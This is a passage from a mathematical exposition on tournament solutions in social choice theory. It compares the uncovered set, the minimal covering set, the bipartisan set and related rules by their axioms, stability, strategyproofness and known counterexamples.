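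In the three-voter election that produces T5, voter 2 can manipulate the Copeland rule, which chooses the alternatives with the most victories. Voter 2's true ranking is e, a, d, b, c, and the rule chooses c alone. If voter 2 swaps e and a on the ballot, a beats e. Then a and c have three victories each, so the rule chooses {a, c}. Voter 2 prefers a to c, so the new set contains something better than c and nothing worse, and the lie succeeds in Kelly's sense.

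The same lie has no effect on MC, which chooses {a, b, c} either way. The ballot change only lowers e, which MC had already rejected. Brandt calls a rule *set-monotonic* if lowering an unchosen alternative on a ballot never changes the chosen set. Every rule that satisfies monotonicity and the strong superset property is set-monotonic. If the rule rejects e before a voter lowers it, monotonicity implies that the rule also rejects e afterward. By the strong superset property, deleting e from both elections changes neither result, and without e the two elections are identical.

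Set-monotonicity rules out manipulation in Kelly's sense. Suppose a lie changes the chosen set from X to Y, and the voter prefers Y. Let m be the voter's least favorite member of Y. Then the true ballot ranks every member of X at m or below. A third ballot can be built by listing first the alternatives that the true ballot ranks at m or above, in the order used in the lie, and then the rest in their true order.

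- Compared with the true ballot, this one only rearranges alternatives from m upward. None of them is in X, except perhaps m, which was the lowest of them and can only rise. So the rule still chooses X.
- Compared with the lie, this ballot only moves down alternatives that the voter truly ranks below m, or rearranges them among themselves. None of them is in Y, so the rule still chooses Y.

The same ballots can't lead to two different choices, so no such lie exists. Brandt notes that the proof extends to groups of voters who coordinate their lies, and that voters can't gain in this sense by abstaining either.

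UC is also Kelly-strategyproof, although it isn't set-monotonic. In the example, voter 2's swap lets a cover d, so the chosen set shrinks from {a, b, c, d} to {a, b, c}. Suppose a voter could lie and change UC's choice to a set they prefer. Then they would like everything in the new MC at least as much as everything in the old MC, since each lies inside the corresponding uncovered set. MC is Kelly-strategyproof, so the old and new MC must be the same set. But two sets related in this way can share at most one alternative, so MC must have a single member. That happens only when there is a Condorcet winner, which UC also uniquely chooses, so the lie could not have changed UC's choice. The same argument applies to the top cycle and the iterated uncovered set.

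Kelly's criterion is therefore no reason to prefer MC to UC, but it is a reason to prefer both to rules such as Copeland's, which sometimes choose a single alternative when there is no Condorcet winner. Brandt and colleagues report that under every Condorcet-consistent tournament solution that does this, a voter can sometimes benefit, in Kelly's sense, by misreporting their preferences.

The protection is also limited. In the same election, voter 3, who ranks b first, c second and a last, can report c above b. This makes c a Condorcet winner and changes MC's choice from {a, b, c} to {c}. Under Kelly's criterion, this isn't a gain, because voter 3 gives up a chance of b. But if voter 3 values b at 10, c at 9 and a at 0, and knows that the group will draw the winner from the chosen set with equal probabilities, the lie raises the expected value from about 6.3 to 9.

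Peter Fishburn's comparison of sets is less cautious than Kelly's. Under it, a voter gains, for example, when their least favorite member is dropped from the chosen set. Brandt and Geist proved with a computer's help that no tournament solution that avoids Pareto-dominated alternatives is strategyproof in this sense. UC and MC therefore fail, but the top cycle is strategyproof. Brandt also proved that if voters may be indifferent between alternatives, no Condorcet-consistent rule satisfies even Kelly's version once there are more than two alternatives.

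### The axioms compared

The top cycle fails composition-consistency. When two versions, y₁ and y₂, replace y in the cycle of x, y and z, it chooses both, even if y₁ beats y₂. The iterated uncovered set satisfies the axiom because UC does, so every round of elimination respects the components.

| Axiom | Top cycle | Uncovered set | Iterated uncovered set | Minimal covering set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
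| Condorcet consistency | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Monotonicity | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Expansion | yes | yes | no | no |
| Weak superset property | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Inheritance | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Idempotence | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Strong superset property | yes | no | no | yes |
| γ̂ | yes | no | no | yes |
| Composition-consistency | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Regularity | yes | yes | yes | yes |
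| Never chooses a Pareto-dominated option | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Strategyproof in Kelly's sense | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Strategyproof in Fishburn's sense | yes | no | no | no |

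## Is the uncovered set the only possible generator?

No, many other solutions generate MC, including MC itself. Brandt and Harrenstein proved that a solution is stable exactly when it generates itself, and MC is stable. In *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions*, Brandt and colleagues found a range of generators for every stable solution.

### The root of a stable solution

The stability test adds only one outsider at a time, so the important thing about a generator is when it rejects a single alternative. The *root* of a stable solution S keeps only this information:

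- If S leaves out exactly one alternative, the root leaves out the same one.
- In every other case, the root chooses everything.

MC leaves out both d and e from T5, so its root keeps all five alternatives. MC leaves out only d from {a, b, c, d}, so its root drops d too.

Brandt and colleagues proved that the root of S generates S. Every solution that always chooses everything S chooses and nothing that the root rejects also generates S.

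To see why, let S′ be a solution between S and its root, let A be the set of all alternatives, and let M be the set that S chooses from A. We need to show that M is S′-stable and lies inside every other S′-stable set.

1. **M is S′-stable.** Take any outsider x and remove all the other outsiders. By the strong superset property, S still chooses M. It now leaves out only x, so the root leaves out x too. Since S′ never chooses anything that the root rejects, S′ rejects x.
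2. **Every S′-stable set contains M.** Let B be an S′-stable set and x an outsider. S′ rejects x when x joins B, so S rejects it too. By the strong superset property, S then chooses the same set from B ∪ {x} as from B alone. This is true for every outsider, so γ̂ implies that S chooses this set from the union of all these sets, which is A. Therefore M is S's choice from B and lies inside B.

The proof uses both halves of stability. The strong superset property lets us remove outsiders, and γ̂ lets us put them back.

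### The generators of the minimal covering set

UC lies between MC and the root of MC. MC refines UC, so we only have to check that UC refines the root. If the root drops x, then x is the only alternative MC leaves out. By Dutta's second condition, some other alternative then covers x, so UC drops x too. Otherwise the root keeps every alternative, so UC can't choose more.

The iterated uncovered set lies between MC and UC, so it also generates MC. In T6 it contains all six alternatives, but MC contains only x, y and z.

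Arbitrary mixtures of generators also generate MC. For example, a rule that uses UC when the number of alternatives is even and the root of MC when it is odd generates MC.

In T5, the generators choose different sets and accept different shortlists, but the smallest accepted shortlist is always the same:

| Generator | Choice from T5 | Stable sets in T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Root of MC | all five | {a, b, c}, all five |
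| Uncovered set | {a, b, c, d} | {a, b, c}, {a, b, c, d}, all five |
| Iterated uncovered set | {a, b, c} | {a, b, c}, {a, b, c, d}, {a, b, c, e}, all five |
| MC | {a, b, c} | {a, b, c}, {a, b, c, d}, {a, b, c, e}, all five |

A generator that excludes more outsiders makes more shortlists stable. For example, {a, b, c, d} is stable under UC because UC excludes e from T5, but it isn't stable under the root, which keeps e.

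*Majority Relations and Tournament Solutions* (Seedig 2014) reports an exhaustive computer search for the smallest tournaments in which various solutions differ. UC and MC first differ with five alternatives, and the iterated uncovered set and MC with six. So T5 and T6 have the smallest possible size for such examples.

Every solution with the weak superset property that generates MC lies in this range. Let G be such a solution. If MC leaves out only x, then the smallest G-stable set contains everything except x, so G must reject x. Therefore G refines the root. G's choice from any tournament is also G-stable, because by the weak superset property G still rejects each unchosen alternative after the other unchosen ones are removed. Since MC is the smallest G-stable set, it lies inside G's choice.

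The same argument shows that the root is the coarsest generator of a stable solution. Brandt and colleagues also say that it is the only generator that never drops more than one alternative, but the top cycle is a counterexample. The cautious rule from earlier, which drops at most the one alternative that loses to all the others, also generates the top cycle. Suppose p beats q and r, and q beats r. The cautious rule drops r, but the root of the top cycle keeps all three alternatives, because the top cycle is {p} and leaves out two of them.

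Each stable solution has its own root, because the root determines the solution. Knowing when MC rejects exactly one alternative is therefore enough to determine it completely. This is why Dutta's characterization of MC needs only one condition, about single rejections, besides the strong superset property.

It also limits how many stable rules there can be. There are 26,254,935 ways to choose from every subset of four alternatives, whether or not the choices come from a tournament, but only 933,120 of these rules never drop more than one alternative from a subset. Every stable rule has a different root among those 933,120, so at most about 3.6% of all the rules can be stable.

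Because the bipartisan set (BP) is stable, the theorem also gives a generator for it. Brandt had earlier derived BP from the Copeland rule, but only by changing the stability test to allow first replacing alternatives with groups of interchangeable ones. The root of BP generates BP under the ordinary test, but UC does not. In the earlier example with a circle of five alternatives and a sixth, BP excludes only the sixth, so every generator of BP must exclude it, but UC includes it.

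### Why the uncovered set is the usual generator

Although every solution in this range gives the same result, the literature defines MC through UC, partly because we can find UC without already knowing MC. The two-step rule determines directly whether an alternative belongs to UC. Defining MC through its root would be circular, because we need to know what MC chooses before we can tell what the root chooses. Using MC as its own generator has the same problem.

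UC is also a reasonable rule in its own right, while the root of MC is not. Suppose again that v beats x, y and z, which form a cycle. MC chooses only v. Since this leaves out three alternatives, the root chooses all four, which violates Condorcet consistency.

The properties of the generator matter too, because MC inherits monotonicity and composition-consistency from any generator that has them. UC has both, but the iterated uncovered set isn't monotonic. The root of MC is monotonic, since Brandt and colleagues proved that a stable tournament solution is monotonic exactly when its root is, but it isn't composition-consistent. Take the cycle in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, and replace x with x₁ and x₂, and y with y₁ and y₂, where x₁ beats x₂ and y₁ beats y₂. When applied to either pair alone, the root drops the loser, so composition-consistency would require it to drop x₂ and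 y₂ here. But MC leaves out both, so the root keeps all five alternatives.

Moulin's axioms justify UC without relying on stable sets, and they have other uses. *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments* (2018) proves that UC almost always chooses every alternative in certain large random tournaments. The same therefore holds for every solution that satisfies the axioms.

Researchers also still use UC without going on to MC. *Majoritarian Assignment Rules* (2026) applies it to votes on how to assign objects to people, where each complete assignment is one alternative. It recommends the uncovered assignments as an attractive subset of the Pareto-optimal ones.

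### Qualified subsets

So far we have started from a stable solution and looked for its generators. We can also start from a generator and ask whether it produces a stable solution. Brandt first answered this for a family of solutions that includes UC.

Each solution in the family has its own definition of a *qualified subset*. Every qualified subset must have a top element, meaning a member that beats all the others in it, and every single alternative must count as a qualified subset. There are three further conditions:

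- **Closure:** if a subset is qualified, so is any smaller part of it that has a top element.
- **Independence:** only the results inside a subset determine whether it is qualified.
- **Fusion:** suppose that Q and R are qualified, and every member of Q that isn't in R beats everything in R. Then their union is qualified, unless it is larger than a size limit in the definition.

The solution then finds every qualified subset that isn't part of a larger one and chooses its top element. Different definitions give familiar solutions:

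| Qualified subsets | Solution | What it generates |
|---|---|---|
| Subsets with one or two members | Everything except an alternative that loses to all the others | Top cycle |
| Subsets with a top element | Uncovered set | Minimal covering set |
| Transitive subsets | Banks set | Minimal extending set |

To see why subsets with a top element give UC, take an alternative x and everything it beats. This is the largest subset with x at the top. Any larger subset that contains it and has a top element would need some y that beats x and everything x beats, which means y covers x. In T5, the subset for e is {e, a}, and c beats both, so the rule rejects e. The subset for d is {d, b, e}, and no alternative beats all three, so the rule chooses d.

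Limiting the size of the qualified subsets gives solutions between the cautious rule and UC. If the qualified subsets are those with a top element and at most k members, the solution rejects x only when another alternative covers x and x beats fewer than k − 1 alternatives. With k = 2, it rejects only an alternative that beats nothing, which is the cautious rule. When k is at least the number of alternatives, the solution is UC.

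Even with k = 3, the generated solution can be smaller than the top cycle. In Moulin's example, each alternative beats all those ranked below it, except that the last beats the first, so the top cycle contains everything. But if the shortlist contains only the first, the second and the last, any other alternative beats only the last of them. The second covers that alternative because it beats both it and the last. So the solution generated with k = 3 chooses only those three.

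Brandt proved that for every k there is exactly one smallest stable set. Whenever one of these solutions excludes an outside alternative, UC excludes it too, so all their stable sets are covering sets, and any two covering sets overlap. As noted earlier, the intersection of two overlapping stable sets is also stable in Brandt's family, so one stable set lies inside all the others.

Every solution in the family is monotonic and satisfies the weak superset property. The Banks set is the finest of them, so this method can't produce a finer generator.

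Brandt's main result is that a generator in the family produces a solution with the strong superset property if there is exactly one smallest stable set in every tournament. This holds because a stable set within a stable set is also stable in the whole tournament, which we proved earlier for covering sets and Brandt extended to every generator in the family. Every generated solution also satisfies γ̂, so a generated solution with the strong superset property is stable.

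### When does a generator produce a stable solution?

Generators outside Brandt's family need an extra condition, which Brandt and colleagues call *local α̂*. It requires that a minimal S-stable set (one that contains no smaller S-stable set) remain minimal S-stable whichever alternatives outside it are removed.

X remains stable when outsiders are removed, because the test compares it with one outsider at a time and the remaining outsiders still fail. The risk is that a smaller subset of X may also become stable, if every alternative that passed the test against it has been removed.

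The characterization applies to generators that satisfy the weak superset property. Such a generator produces a stable solution exactly when two conditions hold:

1. Every tournament has exactly one smallest stable set.
2. The generator satisfies local α̂.

If both conditions hold, the strong superset property follows from local α̂, and γ̂ holds for every generated solution. The new solution is therefore stable, and a stable solution generates itself.

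Brandt and colleagues give an example in which smallest stable sets are unique but local α̂ fails. The rule chooses everything, with two exceptions. From a pair it chooses only the winner, and from one particular tournament with four alternatives it drops one and keeps three that form a ranking. We can use T5 without e as the four-alternative tournament and let the rule drop b:

- With a, b, c and d available, no single alternative is stable, because each loses to another. No pair is stable either, because the rule chooses everything from three alternatives. The smallest stable set is {a, c, d}, since the rule drops b when b joins it.
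- If b is removed, c beats both remaining alternatives. The set {c} is now stable, and the generated rule chooses only c.

Removing the unchosen b changes the choice from {a, c, d} to {c}, which violates the strong superset property. The rule itself satisfies that property, so the solution generated from a rule can fail a good axiom that the rule satisfies. Stability would require a reason to exclude a and d that still holds when b is present. The only reason available is that c beats them, and it no longer holds when b is present because b beats c.

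UC avoids this problem because, as shown earlier, any covering set of MC is also a covering set of the whole tournament, so no proper subset of MC can become stable.

The Banks set satisfies local α̂, like every generator in Brandt's family, but some tournaments have more than one smallest stable set for it, so the solution it generates is not stable. Brandt's sufficient condition is therefore also necessary for the whole family.

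The characterization needs the weak superset property. The earlier rule that chooses only y from {x, y, z} and everything from any smaller set violates this property, because removing z causes it to choose x as well as y. Its smallest stable sets are {x, y} and {y, z}. Brandt's operation returns the union of the smallest stable sets, which here is {x, y, z}, so it turns this rule into the trivial one that always chooses everything. The trivial rule is stable even though the original rule does not have a unique smallest stable set.

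## When do smaller refinements keep the axioms?

The minimal covering set (MC) is stable, but it isn't the smallest stable solution. The bipartisan set (BP), which comes from the equilibrium of the tournament game, is also stable, lies inside MC, and is sometimes smaller. In the earlier example with a circle of five alternatives and a sixth that beats only two of them, MC contains all six, but BP leaves out the sixth.

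### The axioms that the bipartisan set keeps

BP satisfies every axiom that MC satisfies in the earlier comparison, and like MC it fails expansion. The proofs are short because the equilibrium lottery p is unique. No alternative has a positive score against p.

- **Strong superset property.** If we remove some alternatives outside BP, the lottery p doesn't use any of them, and no remaining alternative has a positive score against it. So p is still the equilibrium, and BP is unchanged.
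- **γ̂.** Suppose BP chooses X from both A and B. The two equilibrium lotteries use only members of X, so both are equilibria of the game restricted to X. That game has only one, so they are the same lottery. No alternative in A or B has a positive score against it, so it is also the equilibrium of their union.
- **Monotonicity.** Suppose BP rejects a, and a then loses one more contest. Since p doesn't use a, the other scores stay the same and a's score can't rise. So p is still the equilibrium, and BP still rejects a. It follows that a chosen alternative can't drop out by winning an extra contest.
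- **Composition-consistency.** *Computing Possible and Necessary Equilibrium Actions (and Bipartisan Set Winners)* (2021) explains this axiom by a multiplication rule. If a component replaces an alternative, each member's probability is the old alternative's probability times the member's probability within the component. For example, if a cycle of three replaces y in the cycle of x, y and z, each new version of y has probability 1/9, while x and z keep 1/3.

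BP also satisfies regularity, as noted earlier. But its rejections are harder to explain than MC's, because sometimes no single member of the shortlist covers the rejected alternative.

### The minimal extending set

Brandt's operation suggests another way to refine MC. Applied to the uncovered set (UC), it gives MC, but it can also be applied to the Banks set, which is finer than UC. The sets that are stable under the Banks set are called *extending sets*. A set B is extending if no x outside B is at the top of a maximal transitive subset of B ∪ {x}. The *minimal extending set* (ME) is the union of all extending sets that contain no smaller extending set.

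In T5, the Banks set is {a, b, c, d}, but ME is {a, b, c}. We already know that {a, b, c} is a covering set. A covered outsider can't head a maximal transitive set, because the alternative that covers it can always be added at the top.

Brandt conjectured that every tournament has exactly one minimal extending set. The conjecture is false, but if it were true, ME would be stable and monotonic, and it would refine both MC and the Banks set.

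### The tournament equilibrium set

The political scientist Thomas Schwartz had proposed a similar solution in 1990, in which a defeat counts against an alternative only if the winner is itself a serious contender. The serious challengers of y are the alternatives chosen when the same rule is applied to those that beat y. A nonempty set is *retentive* if it contains the serious challengers of each of its members. The *tournament equilibrium set* (TEQ) is the union of all retentive sets that contain no smaller one. The definition refers to itself, but each step uses a smaller tournament, because y isn't among the alternatives that beat it.

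In T5, the calculation takes one step for each alternative:

| Alternative | Loses to | Serious challengers |
|---|---|---|
| a | c, e | c, which beats e |
| b | a, d | a, which beats d |
| c | b | b |
| d | a, c | c, which beats a |
| e | b, c, d | b, c and d, which form a cycle |

A retentive set that contains a must also contain c, one that contains c must contain b, and one that contains b must contain a, so {a, b, c} is retentive. Any retentive set that contains d or e must also contain c, and therefore a and b, so TEQ chooses {a, b, c}.

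We can also reach TEQ from any other solution. We use that solution instead of TEQ to pick the serious challengers, take the union of the minimal retentive sets as a new rule, and repeat. Dickey and Terzoglou (2026) report in *The Tournament Equilibrium Set Is PSPACE-Complete, Even under Hereditary Uniqueness* that, on every tournament with N alternatives, this gives TEQ after at most N/2 rounds, whatever the starting rule. If we start with the trivial rule that chooses everything, the first round gives the top cycle, and in T5 the second round gives {a, b, c}. *Minimal retentive sets in tournaments* examines which good properties survive such a round.

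Schwartz proved that TEQ refines the Banks set. If TEQ chooses x, and x isn't a Condorcet winner, then x is a serious challenger of some y. We may assume that the claim holds for smaller tournaments, so x is at the top of a maximal transitive set of alternatives that beat y. We can add y at the bottom of this set. Since the set was maximal, any alternative that can still join must lose to y, and therefore to x. So x is at the top of a maximal transitive set of the whole tournament.

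Schwartz conjectured that every tournament has exactly one minimal retentive set. Later researchers proved that this is equivalent to TEQ satisfying any one of several axioms, including monotonicity, the weak superset property and the strong superset property. A computer search found no counterexample among all tournaments with up to 12 alternatives and billions of random ones with up to 50.

### How the conjectures fell

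*A counterexample to a conjecture of Schwartz* (Brandt, Chudnovsky and colleagues, 2011) disproved both conjectures with one tournament. It consists of a smaller tournament, divided into groups P and Q, and a copy of it, divided into the corresponding groups P′ and Q′. Between the two halves, every alternative in P′ beats every alternative in P, and in the same way Q′ beats Q, P beats Q′, and Q beats P′.

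Suppose that for every transitive set inside one of the groups P and Q, some member of the other group beats all of it. Then the original half is an extending set. If we add an outsider from P′, it beats P and loses to Q, so any transitive set it heads consists of the outsider and some members of P. Some member of Q beats all of these, so the outsider isn't at the top of a maximal transitive set. The same argument works for outsiders from Q′, and for the original alternatives when we add them to the copy. The two halves are therefore disjoint extending sets, and no single smallest one can exist. They are also disjoint retentive sets, so Schwartz's conjecture fails too.

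It remains to show that suitable groups P and Q exist:

1. Let P be a tournament on 32,768 alternatives in which no transitive set has more than 30 members. There must be one. If we decide every result by tossing a coin, the expected number of transitive sets with 31 members is less than one, so some outcome has none.
2. For each transitive set X in P, put an alternative into Q that beats the members of X and loses to the rest of P. This takes at most 2⁴⁵⁰ alternatives, or about 3 × 10¹³⁵. By the same coin argument, we can choose the results within Q so that no transitive set there has more than 900 members.
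3. Every transitive set in P now loses to its own alternative in Q.
4. The members of a transitive set in Q each beat at most 30 alternatives in P, so together they beat at most 900 × 30 = 27,000. Since P has 32,768 alternatives, at least one of them beats the whole set.

Doubling this tournament gives about 10¹³⁶ alternatives. The proof shows that the counterexample exists, but nobody could write it down.

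Brandt and Seedig (2013) soon gave a concrete counterexample for TEQ in *A tournament of order 24 with two disjoint TEQ-retentive sets*. They joined two copies of a tournament with twelve alternatives in the same way, with six alternatives in each group. Each of the 24 alternatives has exactly three serious challengers, all from its own half, so both halves are retentive.

The smallest counterexample is still unknown. Yang (2016), in *A Further Step Towards an Understanding of the Tournament Equilibrium Set*, proved that the conjecture holds for every tournament with up to 14 alternatives, so the smallest counterexample has between 15 and 24. These were still the best bounds when Dickey and Terzoglou wrote in November 2026. They showed that uniqueness holds in a tournament of any size if some alternative loses to at most four others.

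Dickey and Terzoglou prove part of their result by counting defeats. If a tournament has two minimal retentive sets, the sets are disjoint, and every alternative outside one of them loses to at least two alternatives in it. An alternative outside both sets therefore has at least four defeats. An alternative inside one has at least three, two against the other set and one within its own. So any alternative with two or fewer defeats rules out a second set, and they needed a longer argument only for three and four. They don't know whether an alternative with five defeats would also rule out a second set.

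The minimal extending set (ME) violates monotonicity, the weak superset property and γ̂. *Minimal Extending Sets in Tournaments* (Brandt, Harrenstein and Seedig, 2014) shows this with the only known counterexample to Brandt's conjecture, which is enormous. The 24-alternative tournament does not refute that conjecture. ME does satisfy inheritance, idempotence and composition-consistency, and it refines the Banks set. It fails regularity because the Banks set sometimes rejects part of a regular tournament. The 2017 journal article of the same title reports that ME satisfies monotonicity and stability in all tournaments with up to twelve alternatives and in every random tournament tested.

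Neither ME nor TEQ is a refinement of BP. In *The Banks Set and the Bipartisan Set May Be Disjoint*, Brandt and Grundbacher (2023) constructed a tournament of 36 alternatives in which BP contains nine and the Banks set contains the other 27. Each of the nine beats four of the other eight and loses to four, and every outsider beats four of the nine and loses to five, so the equilibrium gives each of the nine a probability of 1/9. The nine contain 27 maximal transitive sets of four members, and a different outsider beats all the members of each. The results among the outsiders ensure that when a transitive set includes outsiders and has one of the nine on top, some alternative also beats all its members. Since ME and TEQ lie inside the Banks set, they are disjoint from BP here. Brandt and Grundbacher list as open questions whether TEQ always lies inside ME and whether ME always lies inside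 MC.

### Why the Copeland and Slater sets fail

The Slater set contains every alternative that tops a ranking disagreeing with as few majority results as possible. Like the Copeland set, it contains only c in T5, because the best ranking there is c, a, d, b, e, which disagrees only with the victories of b over c and of e over a.

This violates the strong superset property. If we remove the unchosen alternatives a, d and e, a rule with that property must still choose c, but b beats c and both rules choose b from {b, c}. By the same argument, a Condorcet-consistent rule with the strong superset property can choose a single alternative only if that alternative is a Condorcet winner.

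### Every stable solution keeps at least half the alternatives on average

Stable solutions can't be very selective, and Brandt and colleagues found the exact limit using an axiom called *local reversal symmetry*. A solution satisfies this axiom if, for every tournament and every alternative a, reversing all of a's results and no others changes whether the solution chooses a.

For example, BP chooses a from T5. After a's results are reversed, a beats c and e and loses to b and d. Since b, c and d form a cycle and a loses to two of them, BP becomes {b, c, d}. The rejected alternative e beats only a in T5. After e's results are reversed, it beats b, c and d, and BP becomes {a, c, e}.

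Brandt and colleagues proved that every stable solution satisfies half of this axiom. It must choose a from at least one of the two tournaments. The proof again uses two copies of a tournament:

1. Suppose a stable rule rejects a both before and after the reversal. Remove a, let P be the alternatives that beat a, and let Q be those that a beats. Make a copy and join the halves as in the counterexamples.
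2. Add any alternative from the copy to the original half. If it comes from Q′, it loses to P and beats Q, just as a does. If it comes from P′, it has the reversed results. The rule rejects it in both cases.
3. By the strong superset property, the rule's choice from the original half stays the same whichever single alternative we add. By γ̂, it also stays the same when we add all of them. So the rule's choice from the whole tournament lies inside the original half.
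4. The same argument with the halves exchanged shows that the choice lies inside the copy. But the halves have no member in common, and the rule must choose something, which is a contradiction.

This also explains where the tournament with 24 alternatives came from. Brandt and Seedig's research group used a computer to find a tournament with 13 alternatives in which TEQ excludes the same alternative before and after the reversal. Removing that alternative leaves 12, and doubling them gives 24.

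The limit on selectivity follows by counting. For any alternative a, reversing all of a's results pairs up the possible tournaments on n alternatives, where n is at least two. A stable rule chooses a from at least one tournament in each pair, so it chooses a in at least half of all tournaments. This is true of every alternative, so the rule chooses at least n/2 alternatives on average across these tournaments.

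BP chooses exactly half on average, because it satisfies the whole axiom. Let q be the equilibrium lottery among the alternatives other than a:

- If a's score against q is negative, q is still the equilibrium after a joins, so BP rejects a.
- If a's score is positive, q is no longer an equilibrium. If BP still rejected a, the new equilibrium would not use a. It would then also be an equilibrium without a, and so it would equal q, which is impossible. So BP chooses a.
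- The score can't be zero. As shown earlier, the probabilities in q are fractions with a common odd denominator, so they can't split into two equal halves.

Reversing a's results changes the sign of its score against q and leaves q unchanged, so BP chooses a in exactly one of the two tournaments. With three alternatives, for example, there are eight possible tournaments. BP chooses all three alternatives in the two cycles and only the Condorcet winner in the other six. This gives 12 choices in eight tournaments, or 1.5 on average.

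So no stable solution can be a strict refinement of BP, since for some number of alternatives it would choose fewer than half of them on average. MC is never smaller than BP and sometimes larger, so it chooses more than half on average once there are enough alternatives for the two to differ.

However, BP does not lie inside every other stable solution. Brandt and colleagues constructed a stable and monotonic rule that sometimes rejects a member of BP. In their tournament with seven alternatives, a, b and c form a cycle, as do d, e and f. Alternative g beats a, b and c and loses to d, e and f, and each of a, b and c beats two of d, e and f. Every alternative has three victories, so BP chooses all seven, but the constructed rule rejects g and therefore violates regularity. It offsets this rejection by choosing more alternatives than BP in other tournaments.

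### A characterization of the bipartisan set

Brandt and colleagues proved that BP is the only tournament solution that satisfies stability, monotonicity, composition-consistency, regularity and local reversal symmetry. It follows that BP is more selective than every other solution with the first four properties.

Let S be any rule that satisfies all five axioms. The main task is to show that whenever BP drops exactly one alternative a, S drops it too:

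1. Write the equilibrium probabilities as odd numbers over a common denominator, and replace each alternative other than a with a regular tournament of that size. The alternatives other than a now form one large regular tournament, and a loses to more than half of them.
2. Give a extra victories until it has only one more defeat than victories. By monotonicity, if S rejects a now, it also rejected a before.
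3. Add a new alternative b that beats everything that beats a, and loses to a and to everything that a beats. The whole tournament is now regular, so S chooses b.
4. Reverse all of b's results. By local reversal symmetry, S now rejects b. The alternatives a and b have the same results against all the others, and b beats a. If S chose a here, it would still choose a after a beat b instead. But that would only swap the roles of a and b, so S would have to choose b here, which it doesn't. So S rejects a as well.
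5. Remove b. By the strong superset property, S still rejects a, and it chooses everything else because the rest is regular. By composition-consistency, S drops only a from the original tournament.

Let M be BP's choice from any tournament. When we add a single outsider to M, BP drops only the outsider, so S does too. By γ̂, S then chooses M from the whole tournament. If BP chooses everything, S can't choose more. So S refines BP. Both choose half the alternatives on average, so they are equal.

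Two of the theorem's five axioms, local reversal symmetry and monotonicity, are known to be necessary. The trivial rule that chooses everything satisfies all the axioms except local reversal symmetry. If we reverse every result in a tournament and then apply BP, we get a rule that satisfies all of them except monotonicity. Nobody knows whether stability, composition-consistency and regularity are each necessary. In computer experiments with up to seven alternatives, BP was the only rule that satisfied stability, monotonicity and local reversal symmetry. But small tournaments are often so symmetric that a rule has little freedom, so composition-consistency and regularity may matter in larger ones.

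### Inheritance alone rules out anything smaller

The limit on stable solutions leaves open whether a strict refinement of BP could keep some weaker part of stability, such as inheritance. The theorem by Brandl and Brandt mentioned earlier rules this out.

For tournaments, the argument is short. Suppose F is a refinement of BP that satisfies inheritance, and let M be its choice from some tournament:

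1. Remove everything outside M. By inheritance, F still chooses all of M. Since F refines BP, BP also chooses all of M from M. So the equilibrium lottery p on M uses every member, and M has an odd number of members because BP always does.
2. Add one outsider x to M. By inheritance, F chooses at least M, so BP does too. But M ∪ {x} has an even number of members, so BP can't choose all of it. BP therefore chooses exactly M, which means that p is still the equilibrium and x has no positive score against it.
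3. This is true of every outsider, so p is the equilibrium of the whole tournament. BP therefore chooses M, just as F does.

So F is BP. For instance, a rule that drops some members of BP because they have low probabilities must violate inheritance somewhere.

Brandl and Brandt derived this from a more general theorem about games, which also gives a second characterization of BP. In place of the five axioms, it uses inheritance and a condition they call *rationality*, and BP is the only tournament solution that satisfies both. Rationality requires a single lottery against which every chosen alternative does at least as well as any other available one. In the contest between two parties, a party could then justify every platform on the shortlist by the same belief about its opponent.

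MC satisfies inheritance, so it must violate rationality. In the example with the circle of five and the sixth, MC chooses all six. If all six did equally well against one lottery, that lottery would be an equilibrium. But the only equilibrium is the lottery that gives each of the five in the circle equal probability, and the sixth does worse against it than the others do.

The theorem about inheritance covers only refinements of BP. ME also satisfies inheritance, but the theorem does not apply to ME because ME sometimes chooses alternatives that BP rejects.

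### Do enormous counterexamples matter?

The solutions fail stability at very different sizes:

| Solution | Stable for all tournaments with up to | Smallest known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland set, Slater set | 3 alternatives | 4 |
| Uncovered set | 4 | 5 |
| Iterated uncovered set | 5 | 6 |
| Tournament equilibrium set | at least 14 | 24 |
| Minimal extending set | at least 12 | about 10¹³⁶ |
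| Minimal covering set, bipartisan set | any number | none |

The failures of Copeland's rule and the uncovered set can easily affect a real committee, but the failure of ME involves about 10¹³⁶ options, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Brandt, Harrenstein and Seedig concluded that ME satisfies the axioms for all practical purposes, and that this casts doubt on the axiomatic method. If a rule violates an axiom only in cases that nobody can construct, it is hard to say how the violation should matter to a group choosing a rule. Yang takes a similar view of TEQ, partly because a group can rarely compare many options in pairs.

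The proof that Schwartz's conjecture is equivalent to TEQ satisfying the axioms works by induction on the number of alternatives, so if the conjecture holds up to a certain size, TEQ satisfies the axioms up to that size. The conjecture holds for up to 14 alternatives, so a committee choosing among 14 or fewer options can rely on the axioms despite the counterexample with 24.

But the size of a known counterexample is weak evidence about the size of the smallest one. The smallest known counterexample for TEQ shrank from about 10¹³⁶ alternatives to 24 within two years, and something similar could happen for ME. Tests on random tournaments are also limited evidence, because counterexamples can have a special structure that random tournaments almost never have. The tournament with 24 alternatives has such a structure, and by McGarvey's theorem some set of voters would produce it. Someone who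 can add proposals strategically has a reason to look for such cases.

Whether the risk is worth accepting also depends on what a group would gain from using TEQ. BP satisfies the same axioms in tournaments of every size, and Brandt and colleagues report that TEQ and BP are identical for up to five alternatives. TEQ is also much harder to compute. Dickey and Terzoglou proved that deciding whether it contains a given alternative is PSPACE-complete, or as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time.

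The main advantage of ME and TEQ is that both lie inside the Banks set, so each alternative they choose can win under strategic voting with some agenda. BP does not guarantee this. In the tournament with 36 alternatives, no agenda would lead strategic voters to any of the nine alternatives BP chooses. A group that wants this guarantee may reasonably prefer ME or TEQ, as long as it keeps the number of options small.

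## How much do these sets narrow the choice?

In T5, the uncovered set (UC) drops one of the five alternatives and the minimal covering set (MC) drops two. In larger tournaments, the amount of narrowing depends on how the pairwise results arise. If coin tosses decide every pairwise vote, both sets soon include every alternative as the number of alternatives grows. In simulated elections and real data, they usually contain a few alternatives, and often just one.

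### When every result is a coin toss

In the simplest random model, each pairwise result is a separate fair coin toss, so all tournaments on n alternatives are equally likely. Fey proved in *Choosing from a Large Tournament* that the top cycle, UC and the Banks set all contain every alternative with probability approaching 1 as n grows.

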